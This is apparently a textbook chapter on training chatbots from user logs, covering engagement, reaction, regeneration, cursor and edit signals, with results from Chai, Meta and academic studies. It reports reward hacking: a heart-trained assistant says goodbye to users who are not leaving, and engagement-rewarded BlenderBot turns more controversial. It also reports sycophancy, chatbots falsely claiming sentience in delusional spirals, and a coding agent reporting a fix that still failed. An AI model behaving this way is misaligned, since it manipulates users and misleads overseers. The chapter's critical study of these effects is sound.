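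Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, first tested filtered imitation. They used a language model to find 8,448 replies that users had thanked or praised in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public log of a million conversations, then used those replies to fine-tune models that had no chat training. In 78% of comparisons, GPT-4 preferred the largest fine-tuned model to the same model before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the same number of random replies gave 75%, so most of the improvement came from training on chat replies of any kind. Adding complaints with KTO raised the 78% to 79%.

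Liu and colleagues repeated the KTO experiment in 2025 on LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, using two 7-billion-parameter models. Vicuna, which had already been trained to chat, barely changed on an easier benchmark (from 6.09 to 6.09 and 6.15) and got worse on a harder one (from 26.0 to 21.3 and 24.3). Mistral, which started with much lower scores, improved on both benchmarks when trained on WildChat but hardly changed on the harder one when trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M. Both models did better when trained, without any user feedback, to imitate new replies that GPT-4o-mini had written to randomly chosen prompts from the same logs.

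## Reactions, regenerations and engagement as rewards

Filtering, reward weighting and KTO all need a label for each reply, and a company usually has to infer it from what the user did next. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a toast for his sister's wedding. He reads the draft, presses "regenerate" and reads another. He copies the opening of one and the ending of the other, then thanks the chatbot, which wishes him luck for Saturday. He taps a heart on the good-luck message and doesn't open the app again for two months.

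Both drafts helped him, and he stayed away because he had no more toasts to write. But if the company treats a regeneration as a complaint, a heart as praise and a long absence as a loss, it will wrongly conclude that the first draft was bad, that "good luck" was the best reply and that the chatbot drove him away.

### What each signal records

Only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to an estimate cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026). Asking users for ratings produces more of them, but the ratings may not distinguish much between replies. Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters, asks users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues,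 2023) reports that 84.3% of the ratings were four stars and 1.6% were one star.

Behaviour is much easier to collect, because every user either writes another message or doesn't. It is also harder to interpret.

| Signal | What the log records | How common it is | It may mean | It may also mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs | The user rated a reply | 1–3% of users | The answer was right, or wrong | The user was already in a good or bad mood |
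| Heart or other emoji | The user attached a symbol to a reply | About 0.1% of replies at Meta for hearts | The reply was useful or touching | The user is politely saying goodbye |
| Regeneration | The user asked for another reply to the same message | Concentrated at certain moments | The reply was poor | The reply was good, and the user is curious about alternatives |
| Copying | The user copied some text | Common for factual answers, rare in casual chat | The text is ready to use | The user doubts it and wants to check it elsewhere |
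| Continuing | Another message followed | Known for every reply | The user is interested | The answer failed and the user is trying again |
| Session length | The number of messages or minutes | Known for every conversation | The user is absorbed | The task is taking too long |
| Returning | The user came back on a later day | Known for every user, after a wait | The chatbot was useful | The problem came back, or the user has formed a habit |
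| Cursor movement | The pointer's position, several times a second | Any session with a mouse, if the company records it | The user is reading that passage | The user's hand happened to stop there |
| Gaze | An estimate of where the user is looking | Needs a webcam and calibration | The passage is interesting | The passage is confusing |

Copying shows why the absence of a signal is hard to read. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treat a copy as the result of two conditions: the user likes the reply, with probability $y$, and would copy a reply of that kind if he liked it, with probability $t$. If he doesn't copy it, the probability that he liked it anyway is

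$$\frac{y(1-t)}{1-yt}.$$

Suppose users like 70% of replies. If they copy 80% of the factual answers they like, an uncopied factual answer has a 32% chance of being one they liked. If they copy only 5% of the small talk they like, an uncopied small-talk reply has a 69% chance. Wang and colleagues' method estimates both probabilities and gives uncopied replies partial credit.

Wang and colleagues prove that the training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct. But the log records only how often users copy a reply, which is the product of how often it pleases them and how often pleased users copy it. If 10% of users copy a reply, it may have pleased only those users, or it may have pleased everyone but been worth copying for only one in ten. The method needs further assumptions to tell these cases apart. The researchers tested it on copying simulated from existing preference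 datasets, so the tests can't show whether the assumptions hold for real users.

Session length depends on many things besides the replies. When Irvine and colleagues added a one-second delay to Chai's chatbot, the average conversation became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made it 6% shorter. An unusually large number of conversations also ended at exactly 70 messages, because that was the daily limit for people who didn't pay.

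The average is also sensitive to a few very heavy users. On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% more than 5,000. Irvine and colleagues therefore averaged only conversations of up to 100 messages. This makes the measure more stable but leaves out the heavy users a company might have most reason to worry about.

### A regeneration as a comparison

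Regeneration is the only signal in the table that automatically puts two replies to the same message in the log. People don't regenerate at random, though. MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* reports that users of the company's role-play apps, Talkie and Xingye, regenerate mostly at turning points in a story, such as a confession of love, to get their own "perfect moment".

Suppose users regenerate 2% of replies in ordinary scenes and 10% of declarations of love. If the company labels every regenerated reply as bad, its reward model will learn that declarations of love are five times as likely to be bad as ordinary replies. The chatbot will then avoid the scenes that users care about most. Comparing two declarations written for the same point in the story avoids this error because the effect of the scene cancels out, as it does when paid annotators compare two replies to the same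 prompt.

The company still has to guess which reply the user preferred, because the user requested the new one before seeing it. Suppose 60% of regenerations come from dissatisfied users, who prefer the new reply 70% of the time, and 40% from curious users, who prefer it half the time. If the company always counts the new reply as preferred, it will be right 62% of the time.

A user's actions after regenerating a response can help show which version they prefer. A user who returns to the original and continues from there probably prefers it, while one who copies from both may have no preference.

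### Rewards for keeping people talking

Irvine and colleagues labelled a reply 0 if the user regenerated it and 1 otherwise, without comparing it with its replacement. In a separate set of labels, they counted a reply as good if the user kept writing after it. They trained small reward models to predict these labels, using a log of 50 million partial conversations from Chai.

They used the log to supply the reward but didn't train the chatbot on the logged replies. The chatbot was a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on novels. For each new message, it wrote four candidate replies, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest. This technique, *best-of-N sampling*, limits how much the chatbot's behavior can change. The app can send a reply only if it is among the $N$ candidates, so the reply's probability can rise at most $N$-fold.

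New users then talked with one version of the chatbot for 30 days. The table shows the changes compared with the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Regenerations | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

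The chatbot that prolonged conversations most raised retention only half as much as the one that avoided regenerations. The margins of error for retention were about 4.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A company that chose among the three rewards by conversation length would have picked the one that improved retention least.

Star ratings were less useful. A reward model that predicted at least three stars made conversations 9.8% longer, but one that predicted four stars made them only 1.2% longer, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Since most rated replies got four stars, the useful information was in the rare low ratings.

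Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, studied how such rewards affect a chatbot's replies. They used 3.1 million logged replies from BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot, and trained a separate classifier for each signal. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies to each message, and they kept the one with the highest score. Crowd workers compared these replies with the original chatbot's, and GPT-3.5 checked them for unwanted behaviour. The second column shows the percentage of comparisons in which workers preferred the new reply, minus the percentage in which they preferred the original.

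| Signal used as the reward | Workers' preference | Asks for information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user replied | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user wrote at least 20 words | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The user wrote at least 5 words, with positive sentiment | +6.5 | 41.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| The user wrote at least 5 words, with joy | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

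Rewarding the chatbot whenever the user replied made it more controversial and less friendly, and the workers liked it no better. Pang and colleagues suggest that it may have been provoking people into replying again. A reward based on the length of the user's reply would also count an angry 20-word message as a success.

Each percentage comes from only 200 replies, so the rises in controversial replies, from 34 to 49, and unfriendly ones, from 18 to 25, could be partly chance. The fall to 17 controversial replies with the reward for joy is more convincing. The workers clearly preferred the replies that the classifier expected to draw long answers, so even a crude signal contains some information about quality. But they were reading single replies to other people's conversations, and nobody talked with the new versions.

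### Meta's heart reactions

Han and colleagues went further and changed the chatbot's own parameters. They first compared how well the available signals predicted whether a new user of Meta's assistant would still be active 8 to 14 days later. If the share of replies that a user hearted on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. With the same increase in thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and with thumbs-down they were 7% lower.

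An 8% rise in the odds is small. It would raise retention from 30% to 31.6%, for example. The analysis controlled for how much people used the assistant on the first day, but someone who already likes the product may both give hearts and return. The result therefore doesn't show that earning more hearts will help a chatbot keep more users.

The reward model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that took up to ten turns of conversation as input and predicted whether the last reply would get a heart. Replies with hearts made up 10% of its million training examples, about a hundred times their natural share, so that there were enough to learn from. On later conversations, the model scored a randomly chosen reply with a heart above a randomly chosen one without about 85% of the time.

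That test compares replies from different conversations, so the model could do well partly by recognising a grateful user. Han and colleagues tested whether single labels can teach a model to choose between replies to the same prompt. They took a public set of comparisons, kept one reply from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the pairs. However, the labels came from annotators who had seen both replies, so they lacked the biases of users' heart reactions.

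The reward model was very good at predicting which chatbots would earn more hearts overall. Han and colleagues used it to score ten earlier models' replies to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had measured when it tested those models on users. None of the ten had been trained to earn hearts, so none had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The reward model was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and Han and colleagues advise using it only alongside checks on helpfulness, safety and accuracy.

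They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot. As at Chai, the reward came from the log, but the current policy wrote the replies. It wrote four for each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and training made that reply more probable, with a KL penalty to limit the change. Because this was repeated for about 10,000 steps, the fourfold limit on a single round of best-of-4 sampling didn't apply to the final policy.

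Other reward models, trained on annotators' judgements, scored helpfulness and safety. The three versions differed only in the weight on hearts. Meta randomly assigned users to them and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in predicted hearts | – | +18% | +33% |
| Change in users' actual hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
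| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

This is strong evidence that a company can learn a reward from its log and use it to change how real users react. The 28% increase is well outside the margin of error. The 9.7% increase is less certain because it amounts to only about 97 extra hearts per million prompts. Its 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, and the true interval is probably wider, since the calculation treats every prompt as independent when one person may have written many of them.

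The helpfulness score fell by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. The score comes from a model of annotators' preferences, so the drop isn't direct evidence that users got less help. But both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, which would probably hurt users of a support chatbot.

The aggressive version learned to say goodbye to people who weren't leaving, a clear case of reward hacking. People often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. When one user typed gibberish, the model wished them a fantastic rest of the day, and it said much the same after each later message.

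The goodbyes can explain only a little of the increase in hearts, though. They appeared in about 2% more of the aggressive version's replies than the baseline's. Even if each of those replies was twice as likely to get a heart, the overall rate would rise by about 2%, not 28%. Han and colleagues found that the main change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It is harder to tell whether people were better off with the more cheerful chatbot, and the published results don't include how many users of each version came back.

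Pang and colleagues rewarded continued conversation, which made BlenderBot ask for information more often. Meta rewarded heart reactions, and its assistant asked fewer questions and ended conversations early. Both signals are meant to indicate user satisfaction, so at least one must be a poor guide to how often a chatbot should ask questions.

### Why CharacterFlywheel gave user signals a smaller role

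Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), a different team at Meta, reached a more cautious conclusion in *CharacterFlywheel*. They describe 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, give a heart, thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write a comment on the reply.

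Nie and colleagues kept only the two models that had performed most consistently, which predicted whether a user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up. They used these predictors only to help select training data. The current chat models wrote several new replies to messages from recent logs, and the predictors' scores helped decide which replies the next version would imitate. The researchers decided against using the scores as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, where a policy can keep searching for higher scores.

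One reason was the timing of users' feedback. Users often didn't react to a clarifying question and then gave the final answer a thumbs-up, so the reward model learned to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. A one-step reward gives the question no credit for making the answer possible. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. Nie and colleagues compare the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy, which a later chapter covers.

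Other reasons concern what the reward model can learn from the rest of the conversation. The ratio of positive to negative labels differed greatly between, for example, romantic role-play and requests for pictures, so a model could predict the labels well just by recognising the type of conversation. The reward model also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier. Although an error that raises the scores of all possible replies to a message equally wouldn't change which one scores highest, training does less to teach a model what makes one reply better than another if it can predict the label from the context.

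Nie and colleagues give no figures for these biases, so it is hard to say how serious each one was. The goodbyes and missing follow-up questions in Han and colleagues' work are independent evidence for the first two biases.

The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies, rewrote poor ones and marked needless refusals and stock phrases. They had instructions and saw both replies, which removes some of the faults of user signals. But they ranked the replies by how engaging each one was, so they provided a more reliable measure of engagement rather than a different goal.

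Meta tested each new version on randomly chosen users for a week. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased how regularly and how much people used the characters, by up to 8.8% and 19.4% respectively. The tests didn't isolate the effect of the user signals, because each version also had new annotations and other changes, including the ability to send pictures without being asked.

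Version 12 was the exception. The reward model preferred its replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time on users' messages, a higher rate than for any successful version, but only 43.7% of the time on messages from internal testers. Use by real users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they now try to keep its preference for a new version below 65%. This failure was also one of their reasons for using the models of user signals only to help select data.

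They also tested whether the age of the log matters. They used reinforcement learning to train two copies of the same model, which wrote new replies to logged messages. One copy used messages from conversations with the latest version of the model, and the other used messages from conversations with earlier versions. The copy trained on recent conversations increased use by 10.6% more than the other. A company with years of stored logs therefore has reason to expect less from the old ones, even when it uses them only as prompts.

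### Cursor movements and gaze

Chang and colleagues tried to infer the preferences of people who don't click any feedback buttons. They paid 59 crowd workers to ask language models a total of 1,336 questions about topics from Wikipedia. For just over half of the questions, the worker saw two replies side by side and said which was better. The website recorded the mouse's position about ten times a second and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking.

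Reward models that used only the text picked the preferred reply about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A model that also used recordings of workers' mouse movements and gaze reached 64%. Its inputs included how long the worker spent on each reply and how far down they got, since people tend to finish a reply they like. Mouse data alone gave 63% and gaze alone gave 61%. The mouse was especially informative for long replies because people had to move it over the text to scroll. For short replies the mouse often stayed still, and gaze mattered more.

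The 64% is probably too high, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the parts they later used for testing. When they kept every measurement, accuracy was 61%.

They then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with DPO, which learns from pairs of replies. GPT-4.1 mini scored the results out of 10. Predictions from text raised the average score by 0.12 points, compared with 0.35 for predictions from mouse data. Adding gaze to the mouse data improved the predictions but reduced the gain to 0.19, possibly because the webcam's gaze estimates were noisy.

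Surprisingly, training on the workers' stated preferences produced a gain of only 0.11, less than training on mouse-based predictions of those preferences. Chang and colleagues think this is because the predictions included confidence levels, so training could give more weight to clear cases. Comparing the mouse-based predictions with the text-based ones is fairer because both used the same training method.

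Unlike the systems at Chai and Meta, this one trained on replies that people had read, because its reward model needs the movements as input and can't score a reply that nobody has seen. A company could therefore use it to label logged replies but not to search through thousands of new ones. The workers also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic and rate every answer, so they may have read more carefully than ordinary users. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that success might encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent.

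### Whether engagement stands for satisfaction

The best argument for using engagement as a reward is that people are free to leave. Irvine and colleagues assume that users who enjoy a chatbot will talk for longer and come back more often. This is reasonable for an entertainment app, and it means annotators don't have to guess what other people find fun.

Some of the evidence that engagement signals measure satisfaction is weaker than it looks. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, and these largely agreed about which versions were better with a reward model trained on annotators' judgments. But the annotators were judging how engaging the replies were, so the agreement shows that two measures of engagement are correlated, not that either measures satisfaction.

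When a user has a task to finish, higher engagement can mean lower satisfaction, because a wrong answer gives him a reason to write again. If the chatbot had written a perfect toast at the first attempt, the conversation would have been shorter. A company could partly correct for this by treating tasks and companionship differently, but it would first have to tell which kind each conversation is, and many involve both.

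Returning on another day is better evidence than staying, because the user has had time to reflect and find out whether the advice worked. But it doesn't show that the user is glad to have used the chatbot, since people also return to things they wish they used less. To find out, a company would need to ask users later whether the conversations had been worthwhile, or check whether their problems were solved, and compare the results with their usage. The published results of the Chai and Meta tests include reactions, usage and model-based scores, but no such follow-up.

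*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) suggests that the assumption can fail badly. Some participants exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots over a few months. The rest of a conversation was, on average, more than twice as long after a message from either side expressing romantic interest as after other messages. It was more than 50% longer after a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient.

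The study accounted for how far into the conversation each message came, but it can't show that these messages caused people to stay. Someone who was already deeply attached might have both encouraged such messages and kept writing. A reward model trained on these logs to predict continuation would learn whatever predicts the label, so it would probably give high scores to declarations of love and claims of sentience, whether or not they kept people talking.

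## Learning from users' follow-up messages and edits

Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot for a letter telling parents about a museum trip, and mentions that the coach leaves at 8.15. The chatbot writes a page and a half and gives the time as 8.50. She replies, "Too long, and the coach leaves at 8.15." From this reply the company can learn about two faults and how to fix them, whereas from a thumbs-down it would learn only that she disliked the letter.

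In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much such detail helps. They had a model plant errors, such as a reversed condition in a program, in an OpenAI model's replies to 500 hard questions, mostly about code, mathematics and logic. Two other models then tried to improve the replies, with and without simulated feedback. When the feedback said only that the reply was wrong, which is about as informative as a thumbs-down, the small model Qwen3-8B fixed about 10 percentage points more of the errors than it did with no feedback. The gain over no feedback was 17 points when the feedback pointed out the problem and 32 when it explained how to fix it. The gains for Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger model, were 3, 6 and 9 points, because it already fixed 86% of the errors without feedback.

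Users can also report facts that no model could infer from the conversation. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), a coding agent said it had fixed a program, and the user replied that the program was "still failing in CI", the automatic tests that run after each change.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort the users' messages in WildChat.

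| Type of message | Share of all messages | Share of follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Opening request | 27.1% | – |
| New request | 40.4% | 55% |
| Another attempt, with feedback | 26.5% | 36% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.8% | 7% |
| Praise | 1.3% | 2% |

After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were further attempts with feedback, but that category is broad. One example comes from a user inventing a fictional world. After the chatbot explained what wearing a hood means there, the user asked how different social classes see it. The user could have been complaining about a missing detail or just asking the next question.

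### Rewriting the reply and training on the pair

The most direct method turns each complaint into a comparison between two replies. A language model finds a message that expresses dissatisfaction, rewrites the earlier reply as the user asked, and labels the rewrite as better than the original. Training uses only the conversation before the complaint as context, so that the trained model learns to give the better reply at the first attempt.

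The *WildFeedback* dataset (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains about 20,000 conversations from WildChat, selected for signs of feedback such as complaints and requests for revision. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that users showed some dissatisfaction in more than half of these conversations.

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, developed a fuller version called Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction. They kept English-speaking WildChat users who had between three and 100 conversations and gave meaningful feedback. A language model summarised each user's messages as a profile of up to five preferences, such as a liking for statistics. Llama 3.1 8B, the model they were training, then rewrote the replies users had complained about. A reward model scored each rewrite and its original based on the profile.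 The researchers discarded any rewrite that scored lower than its original. They also dropped pairs with a short or very low-scoring original, or with a large gap between the two scores, because these often came from unclear requests.

They trained on the remaining pairs with DPO, adding the user's profile $p$ to the prompt. Training maximises the average of

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x, p)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x, p)}\right),$$

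where $x$ is the conversation, $y^+$ the rewrite and $y^-$ the original. The value rises when training increases the probability of the rewrite by a larger factor than that of the original. For requests that drew no complaint, another version of the method had the model write 64 replies and trained on the ones that the reward model scored highest and lowest for that user's profile.

To avoid training on OpenAI's text, Jin and colleagues kept only the users' messages and replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama. This weakens the data, because the users' complaints are about replies that aren't in it. For example, if Llama's letter had the right time, the teacher's correction wouldn't apply to it.

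For the main test, OpenAI's o3 played the part of each user and compared the trained model's replies with ChatGPT's originals. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a general set of instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo grades the responses to them. The numbers are the percentages of comparisons won.

| Training | o3 as the user | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 |
| New replies written without seeing the complaint | 46.3 | 34.7 |
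| Rewrites guided by the complaint | 52.0 | 35.2 |
| Reward model without profiles | 47.9 | 77.0 |
| Reward model with profiles | 51.3 | 77.9 |

Guided rewrites raised the first score by 19.5 points, but it rose by 13.8 points even when the model was not given the complaint. On AlpacaEval, the complaint added only half a point. Jin and colleagues report that without the reward model's filtering, the gain on real users' requests fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. The users' messages helped, mainly with fitting replies to individual users, but most of the improvement depended on the reward model's filtering.

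Ten people also compared replies and preferred those from the model trained on guided rewrites to those from Llama without this training 72.6% of the time. They were judging on behalf of the original users, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the complaints from the effect of the rest of the training.

The method also raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, but in this test the users were simulated. Their comments, such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", were reliable because they came from experts' annotations of the solutions.

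### Comparing the model with itself in hindsight

Kleine Buening and colleagues do without the rewrite and the reward model. The model being trained calculates the probability of each token in the old reply twice. The first time, it sees only the conversation $x$ up to that point. The second time, the prompt also contains the user's follow-up $o$, with an instruction to use this future message as a guide. The training signal for token $y_i$ is the logarithm of the ratio:

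$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}.$$

Training makes a token more probable if $A_i$ is positive and less probable if it is negative. The method is called *self-distillation* because the model learns to imitate what it would have written if it had seen the follow-up, rather than imitating another model as in ordinary distillation.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the comma's probability is 0.6 originally and 0.03 when the objection is added to the model's context. Its $A_i$ is $\ln 0.05$, or about −3, so training strongly discourages it. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.7 to 0.9, its $A_i$ is about 0.25, and training slightly encourages it. The method can therefore locate the fault within the reply,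 whereas a thumbs-down applies to the reply as a whole.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises the user's unstated reward. One of these assumptions, that the model updates by Bayes' rule, fits the example badly. Under Bayes' rule, seeing the user's message raises the probability of replies that make that message more likely. People are much more likely to write "I said YES or NO only" after a wordy answer than after a plain "YES", so a strictly Bayesian model would reinforce the wordy answer. The method presumably works because the prompt tells the model to treat the message as guidance, and the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

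In the method's online form, the model learns from users' responses to replies it has just written. In the offline form, the researchers calculated the ratios on WildChat replies written by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which biases the training signal. Importance weights could in principle correct the bias, but the log doesn't include the old models' token probabilities. The new model therefore learns how to continue replies it might not have started the same way, and it learns less about its own typical mistakes.

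They trained four models on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which contained about 50,000 follow-ups. They also trained one of the models on 14,000 random WildChat conversations. The table gives scores before and after training.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
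| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, random WildChat | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, before preference training | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, after preference training | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Most of the changes are small, and the researchers give no margins of error. The biggest gain, 8.2 points, came from the model they had used to tune the learning rate. Language models grade AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. No model gained more than 1.3 points on IFEval, where a program checks whether replies follow instructions such as formatting rules, or on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test.

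Still, the method did little damage, which is an achievement with data this poor. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged replies instead lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the method's gains did not come from copying those replies. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gains came from the content of the users' messages, since any extra text in a prompt changes a model's probabilities.

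### Edits as demonstrations, preferences and costs

The teacher might also correct the letter herself by deleting two paragraphs, changing the time and adding a line about raincoats. The log then contains her request $x$, the chatbot's draft $y$ and her version $y'$. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) shows that a company can use this data in three ways.

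When a user edits a model's draft $y$ into a final version $y'$, developers can treat $y'$ as a demonstration and train the model to imitate it by maximising $\log \pi(y' \mid x)$. They can also treat the edit as a preference for $y'$ over $y$ and use DPO. A third option is to treat the amount of editing as a cost, $c = \Delta(y, y')$, where $\Delta$ counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the final text. Developers then train a model to predict this cost for new drafts, and use reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to lower the predicted cost.

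Misra and colleagues prove that the three ways of using edits, as demonstrations, preferences or costs, each work best under different conditions. Demonstrations work best when people edit until they have what they want. If a teacher in a hurry corrects only the time in a letter that is also too long, a model that imitates her version learns to write letters that are too long. Preferences require only that the edit improves the reply, but the logged pairs have to cover the kinds of reply the new model might write. Treating the amount of editing as a cost works well when that amount is easy to predict.

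Each approach can also mislead. The teacher's request didn't mention raincoats, so imitating her letter teaches the chatbot to add details nobody gave it. Edit distance counts the change from 8.50 to 8.15 as a single substitution, though it was her most important edit. If she abandons the draft without editing it, the edit distance is zero, the same as for a perfect letter.

In the experiments, Llama 3.1 8B wrote summaries and emails, and a larger model, Qwen3 32B, simulated users by editing them to suit hidden preferences such as "brief" or "second person narrative". A thorough user edited for every preference and a partial user for only some. The table shows how much editing the trained models' drafts needed from a thorough user, relative to draft length, so lower is better. The columns show which kind of user produced the training data.

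| Training | Summaries, thorough | Summaries, partial | Emails, thorough | Emails, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Demonstrations | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Demonstrations and preferences together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, demonstrations from partial users were much less useful, at least for summaries. Combining the two signals worked very well for summaries but not for emails. The system in the last row tried all three trained models on new requests and increasingly used whichever needed the least editing. It was never the best, but it avoided the worst results. Training on preferences alone made summaries worse than no training in one case, and it tended to produce models that repeated themselves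 until they reached the length limit. Misra and colleagues didn't test a model trained on costs because the version they had analysed was impractical to compute.

### Mixed results from real conversations

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether the content of real complaints improves training. They first labelled every follow-up in 109 conversations by hand. In the WildChat conversations, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onward. The corresponding figures for LMSYS-Chat-1M were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25, although those conversations came from a set already known to contain feedback.

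Finding feedback automatically was much harder. GPT-4o-mini, with a prompt that improved on earlier work, found only 36% of the feedback the annotators had marked, and 39% of what it found wasn't feedback. A company that relies on such a detector will often train its model to fix faults that no user complained about.

As an earlier chapter mentioned, two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, improved by imitating GPT-4o-mini's replies to random requests. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini answer requests where the detector had found a complaint, either with or without sight of that complaint, and trained the same models on those replies. GPT-4 graded the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. These are the results for WildChat:

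| Replies used for training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| After complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| After complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint improved results on MT-Bench but made them much worse on WildBench. Results with LMSYS-Chat-1M were similar, except that the complaints didn't help Mistral on MT-Bench either. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already make clear what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow such requests less closely.

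Praise was no more reliable as a guide to response quality. Liu and colleagues found that requests that drew praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praise a chatbot for answering requests it should have refused.

Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem using simulated users in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*. Their system turns each complaint into short rules, such as "emphasise real-world impact", and rewrites the reply to follow them. When they trained two models on the resulting pairs, using DPO or plain imitation, the trained model scored lower than the same model without this training in 10 of 16 comparisons.

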